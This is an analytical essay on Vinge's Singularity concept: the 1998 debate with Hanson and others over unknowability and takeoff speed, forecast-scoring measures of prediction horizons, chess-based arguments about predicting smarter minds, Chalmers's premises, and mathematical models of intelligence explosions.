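1. Superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would bring "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

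The second point is much weaker than "completely unknowable". It compares future progress with past progress, and it would be true even if people could still foresee quite a lot. In his reply to Hanson, Vinge distinguished strong unknowability, the claim that the world after superintelligence is unknowable, from mild unknowability, the claim that this world is only less understandable than past advances were.

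Vinge called the mild version "still very credible". He said his intuition still made him support the strong version, but he did not have "any killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds in a general way, perhaps slowly. He gave reasons for his intuition, then apologized because several depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like. This is a difficulty for the strong version, because if nobody can know anything about superhuman minds, nobody can use facts about them to show that they are unknowable.

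Vinge also said that "a more level-headed view of superhumanity", similar to Hanson's, had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He described a creature whose conscious part is not much deeper than a human mind but sits on top of a vast amount of unconscious processing. It would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found this "fairly imaginable" because people already depend on a great deal of unconscious thinking.

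Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke his fans. Vinge didn't, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He included with his replies a short essay from 1996 about minds that merge and split as easily as bacteria exchange genes, so that the losers of a competition survive as part of whatever comes next. The essay calls the posthuman era in a sense "beyond human knowing" but still describes it. Vinge introduced the essay, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

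Vinge conceded two other points. He recalled having said somewhere, perhaps through a fictional character, that after the Singularity people might attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He now agreed that Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals are unattainable. When Peter McCluskey suggested renaming the concept "the transcendence", Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably that it suggests something becomes infinite, which he had never meant.

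The critics hardly disputed the mild claim. Hanson had written that new kinds of minds might "somewhat thicken" the fog over the future, and Nielsen had written that predictions might become much less reliable. On 7 September, at the start of the open debate, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". He found it hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable".

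### Why not call it a horizon?

Two participants preferred to picture the Singularity as a receding horizon. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that people would never reach it, because they would become more intelligent on the way and still think of themselves as ordinary humans. Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators, proposed the term "Concept Horizon".

Vinge agreed on 19 September that a person who became greater than human would be more correct to see the Singularity as a horizon. But he had two reasons for keeping the word "Singularity". The first was the size of the change, which he thought would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", and a human. People had crossed technological horizons before, and the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with them.

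His second reason was that people who cross a horizon remain the same people, and Vinge doubted that this would be true of the Singularity. One could call a child an enhanced four-cell human embryo, but he thought that change too large for the horizon metaphor to fit. He also imagined networks of constantly changing processes, some with minds at or above human level, where it might not be clear who "we" were or whether we had survived.

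This second argument is about identity, not prediction. An embryologist can predict a child's development in detail, but that doesn't make the difference between the embryo and the child any smaller. So Vinge's preference for "singularity" doesn't depend on strong unknowability, although the goldfish comparison partly reintroduces that idea.

### How soon, and how fast?

Hanson accepted that the future would be less understandable, then argued that the real disagreement was about timing. He wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants survived for another billion years and kept improving their technology, they might build superhuman AI and a world we could hardly imagine. Vinge seemed to expect the AI within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson thought this timing was the radical part of Vinge's view and needed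 an argument.

Hanson had already given reasons for doubt in his original comment. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so becoming smarter may get harder as those run out. A faster or cleverer workforce also need not raise the growth rate. An economy growing at 3 percent a year might become a fifth larger when the new minds arrive and then go on growing at 3 percent. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", arguing that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms.

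Vinge again compared faster simulation to the human ability to outpace natural selection, and thought it plausible that the next speedup would look almost vertical by human standards. Hanson complained that this only rephrased a paragraph from the 1993 paper. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

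Finney thought Hanson's version was too simple, because simulations could become larger and more realistic as well as faster, and computers might have little effect on growth until their total power passed some threshold. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double only about every two years. It would then be 32 times larger after a decade, which is very fast by historical standards. Hanson still wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge, who had wondered in his 1993 paper what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the Singularity.

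Yudkowsky made the boldest argument for speed in the debate. He imagined computers that reach human ability and take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of their speed takes two years, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, and speed would go to infinity. Hanson answered that the number of computer hardware researchers had grown without a proportional fall in the doubling time, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers to cut it in half. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument for it.

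By then Yudkowsky and Hanson were also disagreeing about the purpose of the discussion. Yudkowsky (1998), in the thread *Human AI to superhuman*, called Vinge's idea correct but "too abstract to be analyzed", and said that debate needed a specific model. Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his own claims. If Vinge couldn't or wouldn't, Hanson would be content with a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. Hanson wrote that he had asked specifically about Vinge's concept to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy, that a supporter's analysis should count too, and that the Singularity was a real event and not just an idea in Vinge's mind. That answer is reasonable if the question is whether machines will improve themselves explosively, but it doesn't address Hanson's question about what reasons Vinge had for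 expecting this.

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge repeated his two points and added that they left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted". Vinge then ranked the possibilities as if he were betting on them, which he called "really foolish", and gave no reasons for the order. The first was a very hard takeoff through networks of many small processors. The second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Amplified human intelligence and a gentle merging of humanity with its technology tied for third.

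About half an hour later, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson wrote that the concept did not include Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast the changes would then come, which Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend".

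### A retreat or a distinction?

Hanson's summary leaves out that Vinge's second point was about understanding. A change can be big without being hard to understand, as when a national road network transforms a country in ways most people can see. The first point also includes a rough date, "another few years". Vinge had told Broderick that people often speculated about superhuman intelligence a million years from now, when it made "a comforting goal", and that the unsettling idea was that it might come soon. But neither point includes a claim about how fast things would change afterwards.

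One can read the exchange as a retreat. Before 1998 Vinge had said "completely unknowable" without qualification. When critics attacked the phrase, he defended a weaker claim that most of them already accepted. This looks like what critics call a motte-and-bailey, in which someone asserts a bold claim but defends only a modest one when challenged.

Vinge's replies fit a more charitable reading better. He stated both versions, said which he thought credible and which he held by intuition, and volunteered that he had no decisive argument. Someone trying to pass off one claim as the other would not have drawn attention to the difference. Vinge also dated his change of mind to years before the debate, so Hanson's comments can't have been the only cause.

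Vinge's later statements make this reading harder to sustain. In 2005 he said only that the world after the Singularity would be less knowable than before. But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called events beyond it "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and added that this made long-term thinking impractical in a Singularity future. The same comparison appears in an interview in Reason. A flatworm has no idea of opera at all, so this is the strong version of the claim again, without his earlier admission that it rested on intuition. The 2007 talk was about futures without a Singularity, and Vinge may have wanted only a vivid definition before moving on. Still, a listener who hadn't read his 1998 replies would not have known how much he had qualified the claim.

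Hanson's complaint about speed was mostly fair, though "not willing" may be too harsh, since Vinge had offered his analogy and had warned that he would be short of time. Vinge had also suggested signs to watch for, such as lasting technological unemployment or large software systems that engineers build by biological methods. These signs could help show whether the Singularity is coming, but not whether it will take a weekend or a century. The analogy supports the idea that progress would speed up but gives no way to estimate by how much. Vinge was candid in calling his ranking a bet, but his critics found a very fast transition the hardest part of his view to believe.

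## Can "a change we cannot predict" be made precise?

Vinge's mild version of unknowability is weaker than his strong one, but neither specifies what kind of prediction would fail. Someone who says that nobody can predict the world after the Singularity could mean at least four things:

1. Ignorance in principle: nobody can know anything about that world, however good their methods.
2. Model failure: the models people now use to make forecasts will stop working.
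3. A short horizon: forecasts more than some number of years ahead will do no better than a base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen.
4. Failure of imagination: people today can't picture what life would be like.

Ignorance in principle would bring model failure and a short horizon with it. The reverse doesn't hold, and each claim needs its own test.

### Ignorance, broken models and imagination

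AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated that nobody can predict the path of a pinball bouncing between disks past the twelfth bounce. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so 12 bounces multiply it by more than 200 million, and an error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so a superintelligence would face the same limit. But anyone can predict that the ball will still be inside the machine, so even here only some questions about the ball are impossible to answer.

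Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents an impossibility result: people can't precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its goals. This leaves room for predictions that are approximate, usually right, or about outcomes instead of actions.

A long run of successful forecasts about the world after superintelligence would refute the claim of ignorance in principle, but it is hard to see what could confirm it. If every forecast failed, the forecasters might just have been bad at forecasting. A proof would be better, but it would have to rest on facts about superhuman minds, and Vinge's reasons for strong unknowability already had that problem. The physical limits that Michael Nielsen cited in 1998 also count against the claim.

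Model failure is easier to test, and it is the most literal reading of Vinge's phrase "our models must be discarded". Before superhuman minds arrive, researchers could list models with good records, such as models of how birth rates respond to income or how voters respond to a recession. The claim would be true if most of these models no longer worked ten years after the arrival. It would be true even if somebody found good replacements within a month, so it implies nothing about how long people would be unable to make good predictions. The test needs a threshold like "most" because a few models fail every year.

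"A change we cannot predict" could mean one that nobody can imagine living through. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on how to reason about minds smarter than one's own, opens with Vinge's recollection of trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist has to imagine the new world from the inside, but a forecaster doesn't. An actuary can give the odds that a marriage will last without knowing what it is like. Nor does imagining a world make it likely, since a novelist can vividly describe one that has no chance of existing. One could test whether a change is unimaginable by asking people to describe it in advance and letting those who live through it judge the descriptions. The test would be rough at best, because the judges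 would have to decide how close is close enough.

### How forecasters keep score

The claim about a short horizon is the only one of the four that has an established measure. The most common is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability a forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In an example from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, who studied forecasts of world politics up to 25 years ahead, a forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

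The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are worse, and more confident mistakes get higher scores. With natural logarithms, if an event doesn't happen, the score is 0.36 for a forecaster who gave it a 30 percent chance, 1.61 for one who gave it 80 percent, and infinite for one who gave it 100 percent.

Neither score means much without a comparison. If one in ten events of some kind happens, a forecaster who always answers 10 percent will average 0.09. This looks far better than 0.25, but the forecaster hasn't distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares them with a forecast that gives every question the same probability.

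Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, makes the comparison exact. Take the average log score of a forecaster who knows only the base rates, and subtract the average log score of the best possible forecaster who also has some stated body of information. Catt calls the difference the forecastability at that distance into the future:

F(h) = H(Y) − H(Y | I)

Here h is how far ahead the forecast looks, Y is the thing to be forecast, I is the information, and H measures uncertainty. If F(h) is close to zero, no method can do much better than the base rate, though more information might help by raising F(h). A bad track record alone doesn't show that F(h) is small, since the forecasters may have used their information badly.

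Forecastability also doesn't have to fall steadily as forecasts look further ahead. Catt notes that in a seasonal series, forecasts 1 to 7 and 11 to 13 steps ahead might be useful while those 8 to 10 steps ahead are not. So there may be no single date after which forecasts stop being useful.

### A horizon that shrinks from ten years to two

Suppose a panel forecasts the answers to yes-or-no questions about politics, technology and the economy, and half of the correct answers turn out to be yes. Forecasting the base rate of 50 percent on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose also that the panel is well calibrated, so that the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Its average Brier score on those answers is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The average is 0.09 at 90 percent confidence, 0.21 at 70 percent, and 0.25 at 50 percent, where the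 panel does no better than the base rate.

The table gives invented scores for this panel at the start and in two possible later situations.

| Years ahead | At the start | The world changes five times as fast | A wall two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The panel's horizon starts at ten years and is two years in both later situations, but for different reasons. If everything happens five times as fast, two years bring as much change as ten used to, and one-year forecasts become as hard as five-year forecasts were. This is accelerating change, which can happen without superhuman minds. If there is a wall at a fixed date, as in Vinge's image, forecasts stay as good as ever up to that date and are worthless beyond it. The horizon then shrinks by one year every year because the date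 gets closer.

A two-year horizon is therefore not enough to show that Vinge was right. We would also have to check the one-year forecasts, which get much worse under acceleration but stay the same in front of a wall.

*What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus 2026), an essay whose prose an AI wrote, compares forecasting to driving at night and the Singularity to the moment when "the black starts at the windshield". Its notes add that people can identify a prediction horizon only after passing it. This is true of a wall, because forecast scores can't reveal it until questions about dates beyond it are resolved. But under acceleration, people could notice within a year or so that their short-range forecasts were getting worse.

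The wall column assumes that the panel knows about the wall. A panel that didn't know would keep giving 80 percent to two-year answers that were right only half the time, and would score 0.34, worse than tossing a coin.

The test also depends on which base rate is used. Suppose that some kind of event used to happen 10 percent of the time and happens 60 percent of the time after the Singularity. Someone who forecasts the old rate will have an average Brier score of 0.49, while someone who knows the new rate will average 0.24, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues used rates known only in hindsight, and they admit that this gave the base-rate forecast an unfair advantage. If "no better than a base rate" means the rate in hindsight, forecasters could fail the test even if they did better than the historical rate. Someone who claims that the horizon will shrink should state in advance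 which rate they mean.

### What real horizons look like

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, experts looking 25 years ahead had an average Brier score of 0.05, better than the base rate's 0.10. On borders, experts and non-experts both scored 0.15, against 0.17 for the base rate. The horizon for these questions was therefore longer than 25 years, though only just for borders. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and they call it far-fetched to suppose anyone could name the American president 25 years ahead.

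Other attempts to measure a horizon have been less successful. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous forecaster niplav defined it as the distance into the future at which forecasts become no better than random guessing, and tried to estimate it from about 90,000 forecasts on two websites. Depending on the type of curve fitted to the data, the estimate was either 18 years or 75 days for one site, and either 3.6 years or one day for the other. Part of the trouble may be that people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future than about the near future. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2019 review of long-range forecasting published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, writes that long-range forecasts are often too vague to score.

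Forecasts about a simulated world can be scored without waiting for real events. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), language models read reports from such a world and forecast what will happen there. A selected group of models had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at the longer distance.

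The horizon also depends on who is forecasting. The best human forecasters can tell what will and won't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary ones can at 60 days, according to research described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. If AI keeps getting better at forecasting, it could lengthen the horizon for people who consult it, even while making the world harder for unaided people to predict. Anyone making a claim about the horizon therefore has to specify whether the forecasters may use AI.

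It isn't clear how well AI forecasting skill would hold up during a Singularity, though. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says AI forecasters' main advantage comes from speed and capacity, which let them base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis. During a Singularity, those base rates might stop being reliable. Questions about life after superintelligence are also conditional, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that it is still uncertain how good AI systems are at conditional questions, such as what would follow if a particular party won an election.

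### Is the stock market a singularity?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected to defining the Singularity by unpredictability. By that definition, he wrote, the stock market and much of the weather are permanent singularities. He also argued that futurists have a bad record, so a future that nobody can predict would be nothing new. Big changes, he added, have always taken people by surprise. For example, hardly anyone in the 1440s could have pictured a society in which most people read.

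His example does satisfy one of the four readings. If people could tell from public information that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would already have gone up. So most forecasters can hardly beat the base rate when predicting whether a share will rise tomorrow, and the horizon for that question is less than a day.

But one of Szabo's readers answered that people know a lot about markets, including their average long-run return and how often they make very large moves. The same goes for the weather, where scientists disagree about a few degrees of warming, not a million. The market's horizon is therefore short for some questions and long for others. The market also doesn't involve model failure, because the standard model implies that daily movements are nearly unpredictable, and this model keeps working. And nobody finds it hard to imagine living with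 a stock market. The objection defeats a definition that mentions only a short horizon and doesn't specify which questions it covers.

A second reply is that Vinge gives a cause for the change, the creation of superhuman intelligence. The models that people use to forecast elections, prices and wars all describe what humans do, so they could all fail at about the same time if the minds making the decisions were no longer human. The stock market is also hard to predict, but its unpredictability leaves most of these models intact. The cause also suggests which forecasts to check, since forecasts of eclipses should be unaffected. This makes the claim testable, because Vinge would have been wrong if superhuman minds ran companies and governments for twenty years and ordinary forecasts scored as well as before.

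This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it concedes part of Szabo's point.

The definition is now about superhuman minds, and the claim that they will be unpredictable has become a forecast. That forecast needs its own support, because being nonhuman isn't enough to make a mind hard to predict. A simple chess program isn't human, yet anyone with a copy can find out exactly what it will do.

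### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did, which gives a reason to expect superhuman minds in particular to be hard to predict. But *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects the conclusion that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win. "Vingean uncertainty" means that as a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

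Chess ratings can quantify this. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). For an 800-point gap, this is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so if there are no draws, the stronger player is expected to win about 99 games in 100.

One can measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the result of the game it is

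−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

If the stronger player has 30 legal moves and a spectator thinks them all equally likely, the uncertainty about the next move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. This is about 60 times the uncertainty about the result. If the spectator is well calibrated, these two uncertainties are also the average base-2 log scores for forecasting the move and the result.

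Unpredictable moves don't by themselves make a player likely to win. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the spectator would have given to Deep Blue's moves. The spectator is equally unsure of the next move in both cases, but expects Deep Blue to win far more often. The spectator suspects that a surprising move is a good one if Deep Blue makes it and a blunder if RandomBlue does, because the spectator knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win and is good at it.

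Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, even if you don't know where the trip starts. To predict this, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight and can find the way.

### When nobody knows the goal

Forecasting the chess game depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. Suppose the spectator knows about the 800-point gap but doesn't know whether the player is trying to win or to lose. If both are equally likely, and the player is as good at losing as at winning, the chance of a win falls to 50 percent and the uncertainty about the result rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. With a thousand equally likely goals, each leading to a different outcome, the uncertainty would be about ten bits, more than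 the uncertainty about the next move.

A player's greater skill doesn't help a spectator predict the result if the spectator doesn't know the player's goal. A more skilled player is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, so the spectator is almost as uncertain about the result as about the goal. This is the analogy's most serious weakness when applied to superintelligence, because people may not know what goals the first superhuman machines will have.

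*Vingean uncertainty* argues that people could still draw some conclusions. If they found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy, so a powerful agent will probably gather it. This does predict the agent's means, but not its goals. People living near the machine would also want to know whether they could live alongside whatever the energy was used for.

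Chess differs from the rest of the world in other ways too:

- The game is closed. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody has that assurance about a superintelligence acting in the world.
- Everyone knows the possible results. Outside chess, something might happen that was on nobody's list, and a forecaster who gave it no probability at all would get an infinitely bad log score. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *expected creative surprises* expects "infinite surprise" of this kind from a superhuman AI. A careful forecaster can avoid the infinite penalty by keeping some probability for "something else", but that gives no hint of what the something else will be.
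- The ratings come from earlier games. The first superintelligence would have no such record, so people would have to estimate its advantage by other means.
- The opponent is much weaker. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, so the uncertainty about the result is one bit. If several superintelligences with different goals competed on equal terms, people might be able to predict neither their moves nor the winner.

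The chess example is therefore a good answer to the claim that we can't, even in principle, know anything about a smarter mind, since it shows that people can know something about a mind they can't match. It is much weaker evidence that they could foresee what they care about most.

### Can one forecast the event but not its aftermath?

The futurist David Wood forecasts the Singularity and also calls what follows unpredictable, which may seem inconsistent. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he defines the Singularity as an unprecedented break in history, set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans and lasting perhaps a decade at most, "with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee".

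Wood defends this with an analogy in which a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but the result will predictably be devastating. Wood adds that people could also confidently predict anguished discussion on social media, but not what legislators would do in response.

The first half of the analogy does not illustrate a change with an unpredictable aftermath, because only the timing is uncertain. Even the timing is only partly uncertain. If the trigger is a single atom with a half-life of one year, the chance of an explosion is 50 percent within a year and 99.9 percent within ten. Nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for the Singularity. Wood also thinks the Singularity's timing is unpredictable, so this half of the analogy does fit that part of his view.

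The example of the legislators is closer to what Wood needs. Their response is part of the aftermath, but people can be sure the aftermath will be terrible without knowing what that response will be, because these are different questions. Whether the same defense works for the Singularity depends on which kind of unpredictability he means.

The analogy is inconsistent with ignorance in principle, since anyone who knows that the explosion will be devastating knows something about the world after it. Wood also makes forecasts about the world after superintelligence, including that the changes will be profound and that matters will probably be "out of human hands". These forecasts contradict the view that nobody can know anything about that world, and his word "practically" suggests that he doesn't hold it.

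If "a change we cannot predict" means a change that makes many of our present models fail, someone can consistently forecast that it will happen. If an explosion destroyed a city, the models people used for its traffic and house prices would be useless, but the physics that predicted the blast would still work. Similarly, someone could use present models to forecast the arrival of superhuman AI and expect many of those models to fail afterwards, as long as they didn't use the ones they expect to fail to describe the aftermath.

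The idea of a short prediction horizon still makes sense if it applies to particular questions. Forecasters might predict the number of casualties well but do no better than a base rate on new laws. In his 1993 paper, Vinge was also more confident about some questions than others. He expected the Singularity to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, but when he asked what would come a month or two later, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to".

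A failure of imagination is the kind of unpredictability that is easiest to reconcile with confident forecasts. A person can be certain that a nuclear explosion would be terrible and still have no idea what it would be like to live in the ruins.

Wood also cites an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used the term "singular points" for places where a tiny influence has enormous effects. Maxwell's examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest on fire. At a watershed between two valleys, an imperceptible push decides which one you go down into, so you can't predict which it will be, even if you have excellent maps of both. Similarly, someone could believe that superintelligence will lead to either great prosperity or human extinction without knowing which. If the two were equally likely, the uncertainty would be only one bit, though about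 a very important question. Vinge's opaque wall is different because it prevents us from describing the possible outcomes at all.

People who think a Singularity is likely have less reason to give up on forecasting than those who are certain of it. Tetlock and colleagues describe a reply to skeptics of long-range forecasts, which is that giving no weight at all to good forecasters' records implies absolute certainty that "an abrupt discontinuity" has made the past worthless as a guide. Suppose that an event in 2040 has a 90 percent probability under present models, and that a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance of a Singularity before then, which would make the probability 50 percent. The forecaster should give the event a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58 percent. That is much less than 90 percent but still better than a guess if the forecaster's assumptions are right.

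## What do the specific scenarios predict, and could they be shown false?

A forecast that names a mechanism, a threshold and a date is easier to test than the claim that nobody can see ahead, but it is also more likely to be wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, discussed this in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought detailed stories were worth writing even when each one will probably turn out wrong. Writers on the Singularity differ widely in how much they have risked being wrong.

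### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into premises and a conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

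1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies each line with "absent defeaters". The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. By "intelligence" he means only what a system can do, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the emulation is conscious.

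For the third premise he adds a proportionality thesis, under which a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine. The thesis excludes the shrinking gains that Good's definition allowed.

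The argument has a mechanism and a threshold, but its dates are loose. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Because the first premise allows centuries, nobody now alive is likely to see it fail. The third premise is easier to test, because it would be false if AI+ arrived in 2030 and the machines of 2100 were only slightly better despite steady efforts to improve them.

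The words "despite steady efforts" matter because Chalmers's claim holds only "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had heard Chalmers give the argument in a talk, criticized it in a reply published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that "absent defeaters" excluded anything that might get in the way. Chalmers answers most of this in the paper. He defines all three terms, though his definition of AI++ relies on the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a genius, which nobody can measure. He also limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. If the machines aren't good enough at design, that isn't a defeater, and the premise fails. But Chalmers admits that one could classify a shortage of resources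 either way, so a defender could still excuse a stall caused by a lack of chips or energy.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Chalmers separates his claim from a stricter one, in which intelligence actually goes to infinity. The usual equation for this is

dI/dt = kI^p

Here I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, k sets the overall pace, and p sets how strongly the current level affects further growth. If p is below 1, I grows as a power of time, such as time squared when p = 1/2. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, I reaches infinity in a finite time.

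Take p = 2, k = 0.1 per year and a starting level of 1. The equation then implies that 1/I falls by 0.1 every year, so

I = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

After ten years the denominator is zero. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the ten years. The table compares this case with smaller values of p, using the same k and starting level.

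| Year | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

Even if p is above 1, I may take a long time to become infinite. With p = 1.01, it does so in year 1,000. After ten years I would be 2.73, compared with 2.70 for p = 0.99, where I never becomes infinite. Anyone measuring intelligence with an error of a few percent couldn't tell the two cases apart at that point.

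*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a well-known 1960 model of world population, which implied that continued growth of this kind would make the population infinite by 2026. The model fit much of the twentieth century well, as population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but it was useless for predicting 2026. The United Nations now projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

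### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines what difference this makes. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

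If the p = 2 example above improves once a year, with each year's gain depending on the level at the start of that year, the level at year 10 is about 6 rather than infinite. By year 16 it is about 26 million, but it stays finite in every later year because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

Ability can reach infinity on a definite date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before that date. Cycle times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this requirement because they add up to two years. Cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink toward zero, but too slowly, so their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the cycle times have a finite sum and ability rises without bound. The gain per cycle can even shrink, as long as the gains still add up to infinity. Yudkowsky's scenario of ever-faster doublings,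 published in 1996 and raised again in the 1998 debate, meets both conditions. Ray Solomonoff had published the same idea in 1985.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines can bring cycle times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He therefore points to growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date. In dI/dt = I log I, for example, the logarithm of I itself grows exponentially, so I goes from 2.7 to more than 400 million within three units of time. Such growth arises only in a narrow set of cases in the continuous equations, but it is the normal result when cycles have a minimum length and gains grow more than proportionally.

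His own guess is that an explosion would have four phases: exponential growth at human speed, rising growth rates as AI shortens the cycles, exponential growth at machine speed, and a plateau.

This makes the strict claim almost impossible to test. If some measure of ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Many people who saw the first three months would still conclude that it was heading for infinity. Whether the cycle times have a finite sum depends on all the future cycles, so past cycles can't settle it without an assumption about the form of the equation.

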